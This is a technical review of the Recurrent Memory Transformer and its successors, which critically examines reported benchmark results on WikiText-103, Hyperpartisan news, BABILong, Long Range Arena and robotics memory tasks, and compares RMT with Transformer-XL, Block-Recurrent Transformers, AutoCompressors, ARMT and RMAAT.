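The paper's best WikiText-103 score, 23.99, came from a model that combines a Transformer-XL cache with RMT memory tokens. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev describe the cache as short-term memory for the nearest words and the tokens as long-term memory. Their main table lists a score of 24.12 for Transformer-XL alone, but according to the appendix, the two models were trained differently.

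| Model | Memory size | Training steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 150 | 200,000 | 24.12 |
| Transformer-XL | 150 | 400,000 | 24.67 |
| Combined, BPTT-0 | 140 + 10 | 200,000 | 24.25 |
| Combined, BPTT-1 | 150 + 10 | 200,000 | 24.30 |
| Combined, BPTT-3 | 150 + 10 | 400,000 | 23.99 |
| Transformer-XL | 75 | 200,000 | 24.68 |
| Transformer-XL | 75 | 400,000 | 24.49 |
| Combined, BPTT-3 | 75 + 5 | 200,000 | 24.47 |

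The winning model trained for twice as many steps. The combined models also had an auxiliary loss, with one hundredth the weight of the main loss, that trained the memory tokens to predict a fixed special token. A fixed target carries no information about the text, and the paper does not explain why this loss should help.

At the normal training length, the combined model with a full cache was slightly worse than Transformer-XL alone. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev justify the longer training by saying that Transformer-XL did not benefit from it. With a cache of 150, its perplexity did rise, to 24.67, but with a cache of 75 it improved. The paper gives no standard deviation for either of these longer runs, so each may be a single run. It also does not report a combined model with a full cache and BPTT-3 at the normal training length, so the effects of deeper BPTT and longer training cannot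 be separated.

The smaller combination, a cache of 75 with five memory tokens, gives clearer evidence. It beat the plain cache of 75 by 0.21 after the same number of training steps. A cache of 70 with five tokens scored 24.53, still 0.15 better than the plain cache of 75. Memory tokens can therefore add a little to a modest cache, although doubling the training steps of Transformer-XL gave nearly the same improvement.

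Ding and colleagues had already achieved a larger gain with a model that changes the cache itself. Each layer reads the stored states of the same layer instead of the layer below, so how far back the model can draw information no longer depends on its number of layers. With 151 million parameters and the same segment length and cache size in training, the model reached a perplexity of 21.0. Part of the gain came from a separate change to how the model encodes positions, which alone had lowered Transformer-XL's perplexity from 24.0 to 22.5.

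### Hyperpartisan news detection

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev later added a practical task, which was to classify news articles in the Hyperpartisan dataset by whether they take an extreme political standpoint. They added 10 memory tokens to each of four pretrained models and fine-tuned the models on articles cut into segments of about 500 tokens. With four segments, a model could read up to 2,000 tokens.

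The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that really are hyperpartisan with the share of hyperpartisan articles that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts correctly flagged articles, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Model with RMT memory | 1 segment | 2 segments | 3 segments | 4 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
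| BERT | 91.60 | 94.12 | 93.06 | 94.34 |
| RoBERTa | 94.87 | 97.20 | 96.72 | 98.11 |
| DeBERTa | 94.17 | 96.78 | 94.80 | 94.80 |
| T5 | 94.99 | 95.32 | 96.12 | 97.20 |

RoBERTa scored 98.11, above the 96.60 of the large version of ERNIE-Doc, the best earlier result in the comparison. Bulatov and colleagues call the score state of the art, but the lead of 1.51 points corresponds to less than one article in the test set. They used the split from *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020), which divided 645 articles 80/10/10 into training, development and test sets. Ding and colleagues give the exact sizes as 516, 64 and 65.

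A model that correctly flags 26 articles and makes one mistake gets an F1 of 98.11 (52/53). A second mistake would lower the score to 96.30 or 96.15, below ERNIE-Doc's. Getting 64 of 65 articles right is also compatible with a true accuracy from about 92% to nearly 100%. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev do not report the number of runs or a standard deviation for this test, and 98.11 is the highest of 16 scores.

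Differences in setup can change scores by far more than the lead. Beltagy and colleagues' own RoBERTa averaged 87.4 over five runs, even though it processed whole articles in pieces. In the RMT paper, RoBERTa scored 94.87 from a single segment, about the same as the 94.8 that Beltagy and colleagues reported for Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens at once. The comparison isn't exact, because Beltagy and colleagues label their scores as development-set results.

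The improvement from one segment to four is better evidence for RMT than the record score. All four models scored higher with four segments than with one, by between 0.63 and 3.24 points. However, they were tested on the same few articles, and the gains were uneven. DeBERTa scored highest with two segments and lost most of its improvement with more. The median test article has 639 tokens, so the third and fourth segments add no text for more than half of the articles.

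Other experiments make it plausible that reading further helps on this dataset. In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) compared Longformer with BERT, whose input was cut off at 512 tokens. Averaged over five runs, Longformer classified 95.69% of the test articles correctly and BERT 92.00%. The gap was wider on articles longer than 512 tokens, where Longformer scored 93.17% and BERT 88.00%. When Ding and colleagues removed the recurrence between segments from a small version of ERNIE-Doc, its F1 fell from 81.67 to 77.72, also averaged over five runs.

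The dataset is nevertheless a poor basis for ranking models. *HiPool* (2023) describes it as "prone to overfitting and not representative" because of its size. Across six datasets, Park and colleagues found that elaborate long-document models often failed to beat simple baselines, and that models that did well on one dataset did not reliably do well on another. Hyperpartisan was the only natural-language classification dataset Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev used to test RMT in the 2022 paper.

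## Reception at NeurIPS 2022 and tests by other researchers

Bulatov and colleagues presented RMT as a poster at NeurIPS 2022, and the paper appeared in the main conference proceedings. Between the July and December versions, they added the test on hyperpartisan news and narrowed a claim about context length. In July they had claimed "no limitations on effective context length" in a figure caption. In December they wrote that the context length is "not limited by the depth of a network", a limit that does apply to Transformer-XL's cache. The new wording is more accurate because the memory's fixed size still restricts what can reach a later segment. They give no reason for either change.

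### A related design at the same conference

Researchers at Google presented a similar idea at NeurIPS that year. Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues, in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, also pass a set of vectors from one block of text to the next, but only one of their model's 12 layers reads and updates these vectors. There are 512 of them, as many as there are tokens in a block, compared with the 10 or so in RMT's language models. A gate controls how much of the old state survives each update. In its simpler form the rule is

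$$c_{t+1} = c_t \odot g + z_t \odot (1-g)$$

where $c_t$ is the old state, $z_t$ is the new content, $g$ is a learned vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. RMT has no gate, so its ordinary layers have to learn to preserve old content.

Each token in the Google model can also attend directly to the 512 tokens before it, so the recurrent state does not have to carry the most recent text. The closest equivalent in the RMT paper is the model that combines memory tokens with a Transformer-XL cache. The table gives bits per token (lower is better) for three kinds of long document, and the time per training step relative to the middle row.

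| Model | Step time | Books | Mathematics papers | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, cache of 2,048 | 2.11 | 3.58 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| 13 layers, no recurrence | 1.00 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 12 layers, one of them recurrent | 0.99 | 3.53 | 1.24 | 0.976 |

With equal compute, recurrence lowered perplexity by about 3% on books, 12% on mathematics papers and 13% on code. In the RMT paper, adding five memory tokens to a cache of 75 lowered perplexity by less than 1%. The two experiments differ in data, model and size of state, so they don't show which design is better, but they suggest that recurrent memory helps more on long technical documents than on Wikipedia articles.

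Both groups had trouble with training. Hutchins and colleagues found that a model could learn not to use its recurrent state at all and never recover, which they prevented by choosing the gates' starting values carefully. RMT has the practical advantage of being able to extend an already trained model, as Bulatov and colleagues did in their next paper.

### Two million tokens

In April 2023, Bulatov and colleagues reported that BERT, a model built to read 512 tokens, could use RMT to answer questions about texts of two million tokens. They gave it 10 memory tokens, which left room for 499 tokens of text per segment. They first trained it on texts of one segment, then added another segment each time it mastered a length, up to seven. They then tested it on as many as 4,096 segments, or 2,043,904 tokens. By their account, the longest inputs anyone had reported for a transformer were 64,000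 tokens for CoLT5 and 32,000 for GPT-4.

The texts consisted of one or two short facts hidden in unrelated prose, with a question at the end and six possible answers. In the first task, the fact came at the start ("Daniel went back to the hallway") and the question was where Daniel is. In the second, the fact was at a random position, so the model had to locate it. In the third, two facts about the layout of a building were scattered through the text, and the question was, for example, what the bathroom is east of.

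Models trained on five or more segments could handle texts twice that long almost perfectly. At the extreme lengths, RMT did best at finding and remembering a single fact and worst with two facts. Training on long texts also made the models bad at the two-fact task when it fitted into a single segment. Bulatov and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted to the question not appearing in the first segment.

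The result is impressive as a test of retention, because keeping a fact through 4,096 segments in 90% of texts means losing it in no more than about one segment in 39,000. But it is a very weak test of capacity. The single-fact tasks have six possible answers, so the memory needs to hold fewer than three bits, however long the text is. The facts also come from a different source than the surrounding prose and use much simpler sentences, which probably makes them easy to spot for a model trained to look for them.

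The report brought RMT to a wider audience. Smith (2023), in *From 50 pages to all of Harry Potter*, described it for readers of Sifted, a news site covering European technology companies, and pointed out that two million tokens is more than the whole Harry Potter series. Burtsev told him that earlier transformers could use only the two pages open in front of them, whereas recurrent memory lets a model "accumulate what was important on the previous pages". The comparison is good, except that RMT, unlike a reader, cannot turn back. Burtsev expected the method to be useful for DNA sequences and financial data. Smith closed by suggesting that the work may have brought superhuman AI much closer, a view he does not attribute to Burtsev.

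RMT cuts a text into chunks and compresses each one heavily. The notice for a podcast interview, *Prompting LLM's with 1M words with Dr Mikhail Burtsev*, misdescribed the method by promising insights from whole book series without the loss of fidelity that comes from chunking. According to the notice, Burtsev thinks the method's real potential lies in harder applications than chat.

In *Beyond Attention*, a longer version of the report presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that they had demonstrated the model on two million tokens only in specialized tasks, and note that no established language benchmarks of that length existed. They also added two experiments closer to ordinary use. In the first, they trained GPT-2 with two memory tokens on scientific papers. Memory improved its predictions mainly at the start of each segment, where a model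 without memory has almost no context. Giving the model the preceding text itself helped more but required more computation.

The second experiment was on mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean. The model read a theorem, then a shuffled list of relevant and irrelevant lemmas, then the proof. Ideally, it would remember the names of the useful lemmas until the proof used them. RMT predicted the text better than the same model without memory, but training on four or more segments brought no further improvement on longer sequences. Bulatov and colleagues suspect the model had mostly learned to remember the beginning of a lemma that was cut off at the end of a segment, to predict the rest. As with the WikiText-103 results, most of the benefit seems to have come from the adjacent segment.

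### An independent test on long documents

Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton (2023) tested whether RMT could use more distant text. In *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, they developed a variant called the AutoCompressor. RMT replaces its memory after every segment, while the AutoCompressor keeps the vectors from every earlier segment and passes them all to the next. They also varied the segment lengths during training and stopped the error signal after two segments. They had first tried Transformer-XL's training method on a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters, but it made the model worse, which supports Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev's case for leaving the layers unchanged.

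In the first comparison, they fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same two billion tokens. RMT and the AutoCompressor produced 50 vectors per segment, and the third model used full attention over a window of 4,096 tokens. The table shows perplexity on the final 2,048 tokens for different amounts of earlier text. The ordinary fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 6.28 when it was given no earlier text.

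| Earlier text (tokens) | RMT | AutoCompressor | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.42 | 6.14 | 6.33 |
| 512 | 6.19 | 6.04 | 6.15 |
| 2,048 | 6.02 | 5.98 | 5.94 |
| 4,096 | 6.02 | 5.94 | – |
| 6,144 | 6.01 | 5.93 | – |

RMT gained about 4% from the first full segment of earlier text and almost nothing from the next two. With only 128 tokens of earlier text, it did worse than the ordinary model with none. This result and BERT's weak results on short versions of the two-fact task both suggest that RMT performs poorly at lengths it was not trained on. In their 2024 paper, Bulatov and colleagues found that training with varying numbers of segments helped a great deal.

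The second comparison used books and sequences of 30,720 tokens. An RMT with 1.3 billion parameters predicted the end of a book no better after reading about 28,000 tokens than after 14,000, while the AutoCompressor did improve. Chevalier and colleagues could not train the 2.7-billion-parameter RMT because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their GPU, whereas the AutoCompressor fit in 75 gigabytes.

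Running out of memory is weaker evidence against RMT than the failure to benefit from more text. It happened in training, where the error signal had to travel through some 20 segments, far more than the four in the original experiments. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the AutoCompressor's lower memory use to stopping that signal early, which RMT training could also do. The failure to benefit from more text is harder to dismiss because it occurred on real books and in a model much larger than any in the 2022 paper.

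### The objection to a bounded memory

The most basic objection to RMT is that its memory has a fixed size. Older recurrent networks have the same limitation, which Hutchins and colleagues give as one reason transformers replaced them.

The AutoCompressor avoids the problem by letting the memory grow. After 14 segments it holds 700 vectors where RMT holds 50, so it loses the constant memory use that let RMT process two million tokens on a small GPU. At the same rate, a text of that length would require about 50,000 vectors.

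RMT's own authors chose to keep the memory fixed but store more in it. Their Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT) gives each layer an associative memory, which stores values under keys and returns a value when given its key. In the simplest form of such a memory, a single matrix holds all the pairs:

$$A = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad A k_j = v_j$$

The second equation holds exactly if the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Keys of $d$ numbers allow up to $d$ such pairs, after which the stored values begin to interfere with each other. The matrix stays the same size, so an associative memory raises the limit on what a model can store but does not remove it.

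Rodkin and colleagues report that ARMT outperformed existing alternatives on associative retrieval. The model also answered 79.9% of single-fact questions correctly over 50 million tokens on BABILong, a benchmark that grew out of the hidden-fact tasks of 2023. The retrieval tests address the objection better, because the 50-million-token score, though a record for retention, required the model to find and keep only one fact.

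*Mastering long context multi task reasoning with transformers and recurrent memory*, a later paper from the RMT group, reports that an original RMT with fewer than 140 million parameters outperformed much larger models on five kinds of question in shorter versions of the BABILong benchmark, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers had fine-tuned the RMT on BABILong tasks, so its lead reflects specialized training as well as recurrent memory.

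### The objection to sequential processing

The other main objection is that RMT has to process segments in order, which takes a 16-layer model 160 consecutive steps for ten segments.

In ARMT, each layer passes its associative memory only to the same layer in the next segment, so layer 1 can start on the second segment while layer 2 is still processing the first. Diagonal batching, which Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues introduced in June 2025, uses this to run all the layers that are ready in parallel. For $S$ segments and $N$ layers, the number of consecutive steps falls from $S \times N$ to $S + N - 1$, or from 160 to 25 in the example. The total computation stays the same, so the method saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity.

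Diagonal batching does not work for the original RMT, because layer 1 cannot start on a segment until layer 16 has finished the previous one. This delay comes from sending the memory through the whole stack again, which also gives RMT its extra depth. The Google design instead limits the delay by using only one recurrent layer, which processes the blocks in order. The other 11 layers process all 4,096 tokens of a training segment at once, so recurrence hardly changed the training time.

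### Comparisons and uses in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using memory tokens for much more than long documents. Sapunov's Sudoku solver uses them as working space for a single puzzle, for example. Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2026), in *RMAAT*, combine them with ideas from astrocytes, brain cells that help regulate the connections between neurons. Their model passes memory tokens between segments as RMT does, but it replaces standard attention with a cheaper form and scales the memory down after each segment:

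$$mem_{t+1} = \frac{\Delta p_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Delta p_i}\; mem'_{t+1}$$

Here $mem'_{t+1}$ is the memory that the layers produce from segment $t$, $T$ is the number of segments, and $\Delta p_t$ is how much a simulated astrocyte's long-term state grows during that segment. The formula requires the length of the whole text in advance, so the model cannot yet process an open-ended stream, as RMT can.

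Mia and colleagues compared the two models on Long Range Arena, a set of five classification tasks with long inputs. The table gives accuracy in percent and peak GPU memory in gigabytes.

| Task | Transformer | RMT | RMAAT | RMT, GPU memory | RMAAT, GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps (nested operations on lists) | 36.4 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 20.4 | 5.2 |
| Text | 64.3 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 24 | 5.1 |
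| Document retrieval | 57.5 | 79.3 | 83.2 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Image | 42.4 | 54.6 | 64.8 | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Pathfinder (tracing lines in an image) | 71.4 | 81.5 | 87.1 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Average | 54.4 | 63.6 | 68.0 | | |

RMT ranks second to RMAAT in this comparison, which omits state-space models, another family of efficient recurrent models. Memory does not explain all of RMT's lead over the plain transformer. RMT beats it by 12 points on the image task, even though the inputs are only about 1,000 tokens long and the transformer processes them whole in one pass. Differences in training or effective depth are more likely explanations for that gap.

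RMT's high GPU use is also avoidable. RMAAT saves only the memory tokens during the forward pass and recomputes each segment when the error signal reaches it. When Mia and colleagues trained RMAAT with ordinary BPTT instead, its GPU memory on document retrieval rose from 3.4 to 15.0 gigabytes, close to RMT's 18.3. Recomputing segments does not require modeling astrocytes and is a form of the gradient checkpointing that Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev had recommended in 2022.

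RMT did much worse in robotics. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ways of adding memory to a robot control model on 16 simulated tasks, such as moving a cube a set number of times or remembering which container hides it. Without memory, the model succeeded in 17.93% of attempts. The three versions with RMT scored about 18% to 20%, while the best method that did not rely on perfect instructions from the simulator reached 44.51%. That method simply kept visual information from evenly spaced past camera frames. RMT helped with counting, raising success on the cube-moving task from 43% to as much as 61%, but it made the robot worse at finding a cube that had been covered while the robot pressed a button.

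All the memories in this comparison had the same limit of 512 tokens, so memory size does not explain RMT's worse result. Dai, Fu and colleagues think the shallow recurrent layers they added to the pretrained model made training unstable. They used a small separate transformer to summarize the past, whereas in the original RMT the memory passes through every layer of the main model. The recurrent versions also trained on a quarter as many examples as the others, because their batches were a quarter the size and the number of steps was the same.
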